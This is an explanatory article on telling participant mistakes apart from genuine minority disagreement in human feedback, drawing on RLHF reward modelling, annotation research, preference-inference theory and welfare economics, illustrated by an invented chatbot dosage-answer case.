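# Telling participant errors apart from genuine dissent in collective feedback

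## What counts as an error and what counts as dissent

Collective feedback is the combined result of asking many people to rate, label, vote or comment on the same things. For example, a shop averages star ratings, a social media company pays people to mark posts as hateful or harmless, and an AI company pays people to judge what its chatbot writes. The people who answer are the participants (much of the research calls them annotators, raters or labelers). The designer is whoever writes the questions, cleans the data and chooses the rule for combining the answers.

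Collective feedback nearly always includes some answers that differ from the majority's. A few come from participants who pressed the wrong button or misread the question, and others come from participants who understood it and disagree. An error is an answer the participant would take back if they noticed how they came to give it. Genuine dissent is a minority answer the participant would stand by after understanding the question. The designer usually sees only the answer, which looks the same in both cases.

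The distinction matters more now that AI companies train their models on such answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a language model. If more than one person judged the same output, the developer then combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns from the combined judgments to score any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

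The Bradley-Terry model is the formula usually used to link people's choices to the scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 70 prefer A. Training on all 100 judgments pushes the gap between the scores towards ln(70/30), about 0.85. If the designer takes a majority vote first, the dataset holds a single entry in which A wins, and that entry sets no limit on the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, points out that the formula implicitly gives all annotators the same underlying preferences. It can represent a person whose preferences really differ only as someone whose choice went the other way by chance.

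### Seven ways to arrive at a "no"

Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. The chatbot gives the correct figure and stops there, with no advice to ask a pharmacist. One hundred people judge whether the answer is acceptable: 70 say yes and 30 say no. Any of these could lie behind a no:

- a slip: the participant meant yes and hit the wrong key;
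- carelessness: the participant is clicking through without reading, perhaps to earn more per hour;
- a misread question: the participant thought the task was to judge the user's message;
- a false belief about the facts: the participant thinks that the safe limit is lower than it is;
- no opinion at all: the form demanded an answer, so the participant picked one (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common);
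- a different reading of "acceptable": some people take it to mean "accurate", others "as good as a careful pharmacist would give";
- different values: the participant knows that the figure is right and objects to a machine giving out doses with no referral.

These causes can affect majority votes too. Someone who clicks at random says yes about half the time, and a participant who objected to the answer can hit yes by mistake.

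Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, sort the causes of disagreement by where they arise (in the data, the task or the annotator) and by whether they are systematic or random. Momentary inattention is a random cause, while unclear instructions and moral values are systematic ones. Systematic disagreement isn't necessarily legitimate, though, because a form with its buttons in an odd order can lead twenty people to make the same slip.

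Different readings and different values are especially hard to tell apart. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, which they had practised together for 90 minutes. On the scale for how clearly a reply marked the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague scored 4. In interviews afterwards, the strict rater explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was content if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

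Neither psychiatrist had made a mistake. Jafari and colleagues describe a genuine disagreement about values, and it probably is one, but part of it is about what the scale meant. If the instructions had required an explicit reminder, the two psychiatrists might have given similar scores while still disagreeing just as much about what a chatbot ought to do.

It is harder to establish how common each cause is. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Reply length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, and an underspecified request in 20%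 and 22%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error.

That is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of the examples, where a misclick in favour of the shorter reply looks the same as a preference for brevity. None of their ten categories covers raters' mistakes, and the one named "Errors" is for mistakes in the chatbot's replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but the study never measured that share.

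### Mistaken by whose standard?

Calling an answer mistaken means judging it against a standard, and the standard varies. It may be a fact, as when the packet shows whether the chatbot's figure is too high. It may be the participant's own considered view, meaning the answer they would give after paying attention, understanding the question and thinking it over. Economists have several competing definitions of a mistaken choice along these lines. Or the standard may be the view of the designer, who has written a rule or has an answer in mind.

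Suppose one of the 30 is a nurse who knows that the figure is correct but answers no because she thinks a chatbot should never give a dose without sending the user to a pharmacist. Her answer doesn't rest on a factual mistake, and she would give it again tomorrow. But if the company's policy is that correct dosage information is acceptable, her answer is an error by the designer's standard, and a quality check against the company's own answers would count it as one. If a man who agrees with her presses yes by accident, his answer is an error only by his own standard, so it passes the check.

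The participant who believes that the safe limit is lower than it is has made a factual error. Whether the answer also conflicts with the participant's considered view depends on how much correction a "considered" view allows, since the participant would change the answer after reading the packet but not after rereading the question.

Coyne draws a related distinction between three roles for raters. They may extend the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time for, supply evidence about the world or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. Designers who want raters only to extend their own judgment have no reason to keep answers they disagree with, but if they claim that the raters speak for the public, removing raters who disagree undermines that claim.

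AI companies have handled this differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes how researchers screened labelers, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They were, in words that Coyne quotes, "aligning to our preferences", and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. Anthropic's researchers, in a paper of the same year, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a small number for very poor work. The nurse would have been more likely to be excluded by OpenAI's screening. OpenAI's screened labelers still agreed with one another just 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

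### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

The right standard depends on what the designer asked participants to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of task in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In a prescriptive task, participants apply the designer's rule whatever they think of it. A company needs this kind if it wants software to enforce its content policy. In a descriptive task, participants give their own opinion, which is what a researcher needs to learn what people find hateful.

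To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. These were hard cases on which earlier annotators had split two to one. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance alone.

| What the group had to judge | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
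|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Whether it met the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Slips and idle clicking should affect all three groups in the experiment about equally, and in the group with detailed guidelines, all causes combined produced only about 6% disagreement. Most of the 26% disagreement in the opinion group must therefore have come from differences in how people understood hatefulness and what they thought of it, although the experiment can't rule out that the long guidelines may also have made people more attentive. The short definition had no measurable effect, so telling people that criteria exist is not enough to make a task prescriptive in practice.

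If the 100 participants in the painkiller case were given a written policy to apply, the nurse's no is either a mistake in applying it or a sign that the policy has a gap. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in this kind of prescriptive task as a reason to check for both. If the task was descriptive, meaning the designer wanted personal opinions, her no is what the designer asked for. Participants can make mistakes in descriptive tasks too, but the designer has no written policy to check their answers against.

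The bare question "Is this answer acceptable?" belongs to neither kind, and such questions are common. Coyne finds the same vagueness in OpenAI's instruction that outputs be "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Labelers could take it to mean that they should follow company policy, community standards or their own judgment, and the resulting data would mix all three.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in how people label the same item, whether because the item is ambiguous, because people are unsure or disagree, or because several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the answers cannot all be correct. Errors, by contrast, come from things like lapses of attention. Plank argues against the assumption of ground truth, which is that each item has one correct label.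 This assumption works well for "Does this image contain a bird?" but badly for "Is this comment toxic?" *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) goes further and allows individual ground truths, so an annotator can differ from everyone else without being wrong.

Xu and colleagues describe a real case in which 100 annotators decided whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence that says the same of technological advances generally. Eighty-two answered that it follows, 17 that it may or may not, and one that the two sentences contradict each other. The 17 have a point, since what is generally true of technology need not be true of electronics. The one who saw a contradiction probably made a mistake, judging by the two sentences themselves, but being outnumbered 99 to one doesn't prove it.

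The weak point in this idea is the word "plausible". *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a similar definition, in which errors are labels that people assign for invalid reasons, but somebody has to decide which reasons are valid. A misclick is clearly an error. Whether the nurse or the participant with the wrong limit in mind made an error depends on the standard, which the designer normally chooses. Plank asked for more theory on what separates errors from hard cases, and three years later Xu and colleagues still called separating them reliably a challenge.

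### What each failure costs

Errors that stay in the data make the trained model worse. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, report that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can bring a 30% drop in performance. That figure comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, and describes data that are already very bad. Gao's team used a large model as the gold standard, flipped a controlled share of its preferences and trained a smaller model on the result. They then measured how often the gold standard preferred the smaller model's output after this training to its output before. When less than 30% of preferences were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with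 45% flipped, training still improved the model overall.

Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy preferences in actual use at 20 to 40%. But "noisy" here means at odds with a gold standard, such as the preferences of experts, so the nurse's answer and the misclick both count as noise. In the painkiller case, if the designer's answer is yes, the noise rate is 30%, whatever the 30 who disagreed had in mind. The remedy that worked best in the experiments was to drop pairs on which the gold standard had no confident preference. It did not help with purely random flips, which were the closest thing to slips in the study. It did help where flips clustered on close calls, but it discarded more than half the data, and close calls are also where reasonable people are most likely to differ.

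Removing dissent harms people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several views are valid, the rule for combining them determines which ones reach the learning system. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one reply well above the other even when annotators were divided, much as they did when annotators largely agreed. A chatbot trained on such scores learns to serve one side of the disagreement.

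The minority may also be better informed. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If these annotators are the majority, a majority vote can label harmless posts as toxic, and a filter for outliers can remove the people who read the dialect correctly. A win rate like the one in Gao's experiments would not reflect that loss if the gold standard came from the same majority.

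## What the answers alone cannot show

Keeping dissent while removing errors would be easier if the designer at least knew how many of the minority answers were errors. One round of yes-or-no answers doesn't settle even that. In the painkiller case, let p be the share of participants who really hold that the chatbot's answer is acceptable, and let e be the chance that any participant, whatever their view, gives the wrong answer by mistake. A yes comes either from someone who holds yes and answers correctly or from someone who holds no and slips. The expected share of yes answers is therefore

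p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

The designer sees only the 0.70 and has to infer both p and the error rate from it. If nobody errs, p is 0.70. If one participant in ten errs, p is 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If three in ten err, p is 1, so everybody finds the answer acceptable and every no is a mistake. Any error rate from 0 to 30% fits, each with its own value of p. Recruiting more participants would make the 0.70 more precise but would not narrow this range.

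Asking everyone the same question again gives the designer a second number, the share of participants who change their answer. A participant changes their answer if exactly one of the two was an error. If errors are independent, meaning that an error the first time doesn't affect the chance of one the second time, the chance of a change is 2e(1 − e), where e is the chance of an error on each answer.

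| Share who hold yes | Error rate | Yes answers in 100 | Expected errors among the 30 no answers | Participants who change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 10% | 70 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 70 | 30 | 42% |

With only 100 participants, the estimate is rough. If 18 of them change their answer, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 26. That puts the error rate between about 5% and 15%, and the share whose true view is yes between about 72% and 79%, even if the designer treats the observed 70% as exact.

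### When a second answer misleads

The calculation depends on the errors being independent, and many aren't. Suppose that all 30 participants who said no had misread the task and were judging the user's message. They would misread the task again and give the same answer, and the designer would conclude that the error rate was zero.

A real change of mind has the opposite effect, because the formula counts it as a slip. For example, the participant with the wrong safe limit in mind might read the packet between the two rounds and switch to yes. Both answers would be what the participant believed at the time.

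Memory also hides errors. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but half of the participants remember their first answer and repeat it. Only 9% then change their answer, so the designer infers an error rate of about 5%.

The formula also assumes that everyone errs equally often. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) avoids this assumption by comparing how often two different people disagree with how often one person changes their answer when asked again. It shows that the gap between the two rates measures the disagreement that persists. In the painkiller case, two participants picked at random disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If 18% of participants change their own answer, stable differences between people account for the other 24 percentage points. If 42% change, there are no stable differences. Repeated answers still have to be independent, and Saravanan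 and colleagues caution that a stable difference may come from different values or just from a different reading of the task.

Some participants may have no opinion. If 40 out of 100 hold yes and the other 60 have no view but are forced to choose, and do so at random, the expected result is again 70 to 30. Asked twice, about 30% of all participants would change their answer. Both figures would be about the same if everyone had an opinion, 82% held yes and the error rate was 18%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions plus a "no opinion" option are enough to separate persistent disagreement from missing opinions, and that neither is enough alone. They tested this only on simulated data built to match their assumptions. Real participants without an opinion might not use the option.

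### Goals and the ways people pursue them

Another explanation of the 70% is that everybody holds no and the error rate is 70%, since the formula also gives 0.70 in that case. Asking a second time doesn't rule this out, because the expected share of people whose two answers differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, the same as when everybody holds yes and 30% err. In general, replacing p with 1 − p and e with 1 − e changes neither number. The designer dismisses this explanation by assuming that people usually press the button they mean to press, which is sensible but isn't derived from the answers.

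Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a far more general result of this kind. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what someone does and infers what they want. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner is the process that turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and slips. Together the two produce a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann give the machine the whole policy from the start, so more observation couldn't help. The machine only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

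1. Any reward function at all is compatible with the policy. There is always some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, if only one that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless.
2. The machine therefore needs a reason to favour some pairs over others. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question.
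3. Every compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
4. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few lines of program to the policy. The person wants nothing and just acts this way; or wants exactly what they do at every moment, and is perfectly rational; or wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time.
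5. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which the person has the opposite wants and a planner that works against them. The behaviour is identical and the program hardly any longer.
6. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

The last claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details. The other steps are proved, provided that short programs in the chosen language can express simple operations, such as adding a minus sign. Even without the conjecture, the mirror image shows that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from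 the exact opposite.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how ordinary but opposite motives, paired with opposite beliefs, can plausibly lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

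### What it takes to get past the theorem

In practice, nobody relies on behaviour and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. "Participants usually press the button they mean to" is a modest assumption, and it rules out the mirror image in the painkiller case. "Anyone who objects to a correct dose must have misunderstood the question" is much less modest, and it would class the nurse's dissent as an error. The participants' answers fit both assumptions equally well. There is no neutral judge to appeal to either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which judgments of rationality varied between cultures and between people,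 and in which the order of the questions affected how people judged their own values.

Another reply is to model particular biases. For instance, some researchers have modeled how a short-sighted planner behaves, then estimated the short-sightedness and the preferences together. This works if the researcher has included the bias in the model and it really is a bias. A person who takes a smaller payment today over a larger one next year may be impatient in a way they will regret, or may need the money now to pay rent.

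It also helps to collect other kinds of data. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still have to assume that the variable labelled "cards" refers to cards. Researchers can ask people why they answered as they did, but a policy covers everything a person would do, including what they would say when asked, so the theorem also applies to their explanations. Asking is still worthwhile because explanations are useful evidence if we assume that people mostly describe their reasons honestly and accurately, which is a weaker assumption than most of the alternatives.

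### Noisy choices and different tastes

The same ambiguity turns up in the statistical models that economists use to estimate tastes from choices. In a logit model (the Bradley-Terry formula is the version for two options), a person gives each feature of an option a weight, adds up the weighted features and a random term for everything the researcher didn't measure, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose one rater's estimated weights are 2 for the accuracy of a chatbot's reply and 1 for its brevity, and another's are 1 and 0.5. The second rater may care half as much about both features, or may care as much as the first but have a random term twice as large. The totals have no natural unit, so both descriptions predict the same choices.

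*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) took up the argument that much of what looks like variation in taste is really variation in how randomly consumers choose. It introduced a model that allows for both, and many researchers then used it to separate the two. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, argue that the model cannot do this. People who choose less randomly have larger weights on everything, so their weights rise together, but weights can also rise together for other reasons.

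Hess and Train give the example of a programme that offers rebates and loans to people who buy efficient appliances. Some customers like any kind of financial help, which makes the weights on rebates and loans rise together. Others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation between the weights. Differences in how randomly customers choose raise it again. If a researcher estimates a correlation of 0.3, that figure is the net result of all three effects, and the choices alone don't show how much each contributed. A researcher whose model lets the weights correlate only through randomness will attribute the whole correlation to it. Hess and Train end with a list of statements from published papers, submissions and referees' reports that make this mistake.

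Some differences in taste can still be told apart from randomness. Extra randomness shrinks all of a person's weights in the same proportion, so it can't change the ratio between them or turn a positive weight into a negative one. If the nurse judged 200 varied replies, the model could give her a clearly negative weight on doses without a referral, where most participants had a positive one. Randomness alone would not explain that difference, though a consistent misreading might. Few annotation projects, however, estimate weights for each rater.

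### What a reward model learns when the cause is hidden

The reward models used in RLHF usually have even less information, because they receive the replies and the raters' choices but not who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they applied or a lapse of judgment. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options, a standard reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats another option.

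Suppose the painkiller question gets three replies. Reply A gives the correct dose, B gives the dose and recommends asking a pharmacist, and C refuses to answer. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Reply | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A: dose only | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B: dose and referral | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
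| C: refusal | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If the 40 sincerely object to doses without a referral, B is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. But if the 40 misread their instructions and would otherwise have agreed with the others, then all 100 raters really prefer A, and A should score highest. The model learns the same scores in both cases because it receives the same comparisons.

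Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 pretend to prefer the refusal to B, B's Borda count falls to 0.40 and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. A misreported preference is deliberate but insincere, so it is neither a mistake nor honest dissent.

The answers also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of users gain 1 point from seeing other content and 20% gain 10 points from learning about the grant, the grant information is worth 2 points on average and the other content 0.8. Yet the other content wins the vote by 80 to 20. The vote would be the same if all users preferred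 the other content and 20% misclicked. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar result for any data that lack information about the annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data, and only 53% on the two combined without labels showing which criterion applied. The method detected that something hidden was dividing the data, but it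 doesn't identify what. In another dataset, careless raters might cause the same drop.

### Several answers from each person

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) examines how much of this a designer could recover by getting several answers from each participant. It builds on an earlier proof that one comparison per person can fail to identify the option with the highest average benefit, no matter how many people take part. Repeated comparisons help because they show how consistently each person chooses. In a Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks A over B nine times out of ten has a stronger preference for A than someone who picks it six times out of ten.

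The number of repeats needed depends on how close the options are. The obvious method is to estimate each person's strength of preference and average the estimates, but this can require four times as many repeats each time the gap between two options halves. Aiyer and Shao found methods that need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the gap halves, and proved that no method can improve on that rate. One of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats per person on average.

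However, these results assume that repeated answers are independent and that everyone chooses with the same, known amount of randomness. The second assumption assumes away the ambiguity that Hess and Train describe. A careful rater with a mild preference for A will pick it ten times out of ten, and the method will overestimate how strong that preference is. A distracted rater with a strong preference will seem nearly indifferent.

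Suitable data are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao mention that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) needs fewer answers per person because it estimates everyone's preferences jointly, so each person's answers help fill gaps in other people's. This presumably works least well for participants whose views resemble nobody else's, and those participants are also the easiest to mistake for careless ones.

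### Response times

A designer can also record how long each answer took. Psychologists have found that in many kinds of decision, people choose faster when the difference between the options is larger, and *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) relies on this finding. A quick answer therefore suggests a strong preference, while a slow one suggests that the person found the options almost equally good.

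They use this to find out whether the majority's choice is also the better one on average, which it isn't always. In one of their examples, people with varying attitudes to risk choose between a guaranteed payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. People choose the guaranteed payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average value to them because those who prefer it value it highly.

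For this to happen, the minority's preferences must be stronger than the majority's, and then the minority's answers should be fast. The test follows from that. Let F_yes(t) be the share of yes answers that arrive within t seconds, and F_no(t) the same for no answers. With a 70/30 split, yes is better on average if

F_no(t) ≤ (70/30) × F_yes(t) for every t.

The test's condition is that at every point in time, at least as many people have said yes as have said no. If 25 yes answers and 10 no answers have come in after five seconds, the condition holds at that point. If 12 yes answers and 20 no answers have come in, it fails, and the designer can't draw a conclusion either way. Unlike a test based on choices alone, this one requires no assumption about how the randomness in people's choices is distributed. But when the data come from many people instead of one person choosing repeatedly, it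 requires that naturally fast and slow people are spread evenly across the two sides.

The test is about the average preference and doesn't identify which of the 30 made a mistake. A slow no could come from someone who was almost indifferent, or from the nurse, who read the reply twice before rejecting it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that researchers will have to separate the time spent choosing from the time spent reading or thinking about consequences. When chatbot replies are several paragraphs long, people may spend most of the time reading.

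Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI training in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They assume a drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them. Stronger preferences tend to produce faster decisions. Their method weights each choice according to how long it took, giving the most weight to very quick choices, and averages the results. If the model is right, this recovers the population's average preference from a single anonymous choice per person, which is impossible with choices alone.

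The method was tested on 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the participants' average preferences, the estimate reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them. The gain is small, and the decisions were far simpler than comparing two chatbot replies. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

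The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary, and careless raters are the extreme case. If someone pressed the first button after one second without reading either reply, the method would count that answer in the average as a very strong preference.

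## How welfare economists decide that a choice was a mistake

A designer who uses repeated answers or response times still has to make assumptions about which answers to trust. Welfare economists have argued about such assumptions for about twenty years. They study whether policies leave people better or worse off, and traditionally they judge this by what people choose. If Norma would pick a salad over a sandwich, they conclude that she is better off with the salad, without having to judge the two meals themselves. This method works only if Norma's choices are consistent.

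Welfare economists often don't decide whether a particular choice was a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler on how much students valued a coffee mug. One group chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Another group was given the mug first and then asked at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Everyone went home with either a mug or some money, so both groups faced essentially the same choice. The gap is hard to justify, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

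### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to respect people's choices where they agree and to leave the matter open where they conflict. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The second part, d, covers anything about the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options. Their central definition is then:

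x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in any situation where both x and y are available.

Suppose one student's valuation of the mug moved between $3.12 and $7.12 depending on the setting. That student always prefers $8 to the mug and the mug to $3, so both rankings stand. But this rule gives no answer on whether the student is better off with the mug or with $5, because that preference changes with the setting.

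The rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and then had to choose from all three. If she takes A, she has taken it with C available, which by assumption she never does. Taking B or C leads to the same kind of contradiction, so the three rankings can't all hold. The rule also never ranks another available option above one that the person picked in a situation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule ranks more pairs than any other rule with this second property.

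### One rater, three wordings

In the painkiller case, reply A gives only the dose, while reply B gives the dose and then advises asking a pharmacist. A designer asks one rater to compare them on three occasions, wording the request differently each time.

| Wording | Reply she clicks | Reply she therefore prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | A | A |
| Which reply would you send? | A | A |
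| Which reply is worse? | A | B |

She has chosen A when B was available and B when A was available, so neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. The two-to-one majority doesn't change this, and a 99-to-one majority wouldn't either. Still, if she also compared each reply with a refusal and didn't prefer the refusal under any wording, the designer would know that both replies rank above it.

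To get further, the designer has to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that the person misperceived the options, for example because of a lapse of attention or memory. They imagine someone who chooses x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, they would respect the choice of x. The evidence can come from a brain scan or simply from a factual question that the person gets wrong. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in sound ones.

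The designer might find any of the following:

- Asked afterwards what the third question was, the rater says "which reply was better". She had missed the word "worse" and clicked the reply she liked. The designer discards the third wording, and A ranks above B.
- A screen recording shows that under the first two wordings she never scrolled down to the pharmacist advice at the end of B. The designer discards those two, and B ranks above A.
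- She read everything each time. Looking for merits made her think of brevity, and looking for faults made her think of the missing advice. The designer discards nothing, and the two replies stay unranked.

Her clicks are the same in all three cases, so the ranking depends on the evidence about how she read and on how much evidence the designer considers enough. Discarding situations can add rankings under P* but never remove them, so a designer who wants a definite result will always be tempted to discard more.

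Bernheim and Rangel consider ignoring isolated choices that don't fit with a person's others. But they point out that any choice looks coherent on its own, and they have no general test for how many choices must fit together. In the second case above, this approach would discard the only answer she gave after reading both replies.

Another option would be to ask the rater which of her answers should count. They call this a meta-choice and argue that it is just one more choice situation, which may conflict with the others. Using it to settle the conflict assumes that people judge better when they review than when they answer. The designer could ask her whether she accepts that assumption, but that answer would need to be justified too, and so on without end. This is a problem for any system in which people review their own labels. Reviews can still provide evidence of a misperception, as when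 a rater says "I missed the word 'worse'", but a statement like "I now prefer B" is only another choice.

The designer makes a value judgment before collecting any answers, by deciding what belongs to the option and what belongs to the setting. If the second question had been "Which reply would you send to your mother?", a different answer could be an inconsistency or a sensible judgment about a different user. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will separate option from setting in different ways.

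The rule also depends on how hard the designer looks for conflicts. A designer who asks each question once, in one wording, will find none and will treat every answer, including slips, as unambiguous. If the designer asks fifty times, the answers will probably include a slip, and a single slip that goes unrecognized is enough to leave two replies unranked. The definition is based on what a person is willing to choose, which the designer first has to estimate from noisy answers.

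### Misunderstanding the options

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim (2016) objects that this is circular, because economists also infer true preferences from the choices that weren't mistakes. He instead counts a choice as a mistake if the person's picture of the options conflicts with information that was available to them, which he calls characterization failure, and if they would have chosen differently without that failure.

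In his example, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it. In fact, the yellow box holds pears and the red one holds apples. She may still like pears better than apples, in which case she chose the right box. Her choice was a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking inside both.

Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and wishes she had taken the red one, she may simply have changed her mind, but if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified the error. Similarly, when a rater looks back at an old label, "I thought I was judging the user's message" is much stronger evidence of an error than "I would answer differently now".

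A harder example involves two investments. One invests $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, since 10 × 1.06^15 is about 24. Suppose Norman would pay less for the first. He probably misjudged that one, because its description is harder to understand, but Bernheim wants evidence. If Norman fails a test on compound interest, the analyst can discard what he would pay for the first investment and keep what he would pay for the second.

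He criticises a well-known study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft for skipping this step. Shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax, and the researchers treated purchases under the ordinary tags as mistaken. But their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Shoppers may have forgotten it at the shelf, which would be a mistake, or the new tags may have made them think about handing money to the government, in which case they were weighing the same facts differently.

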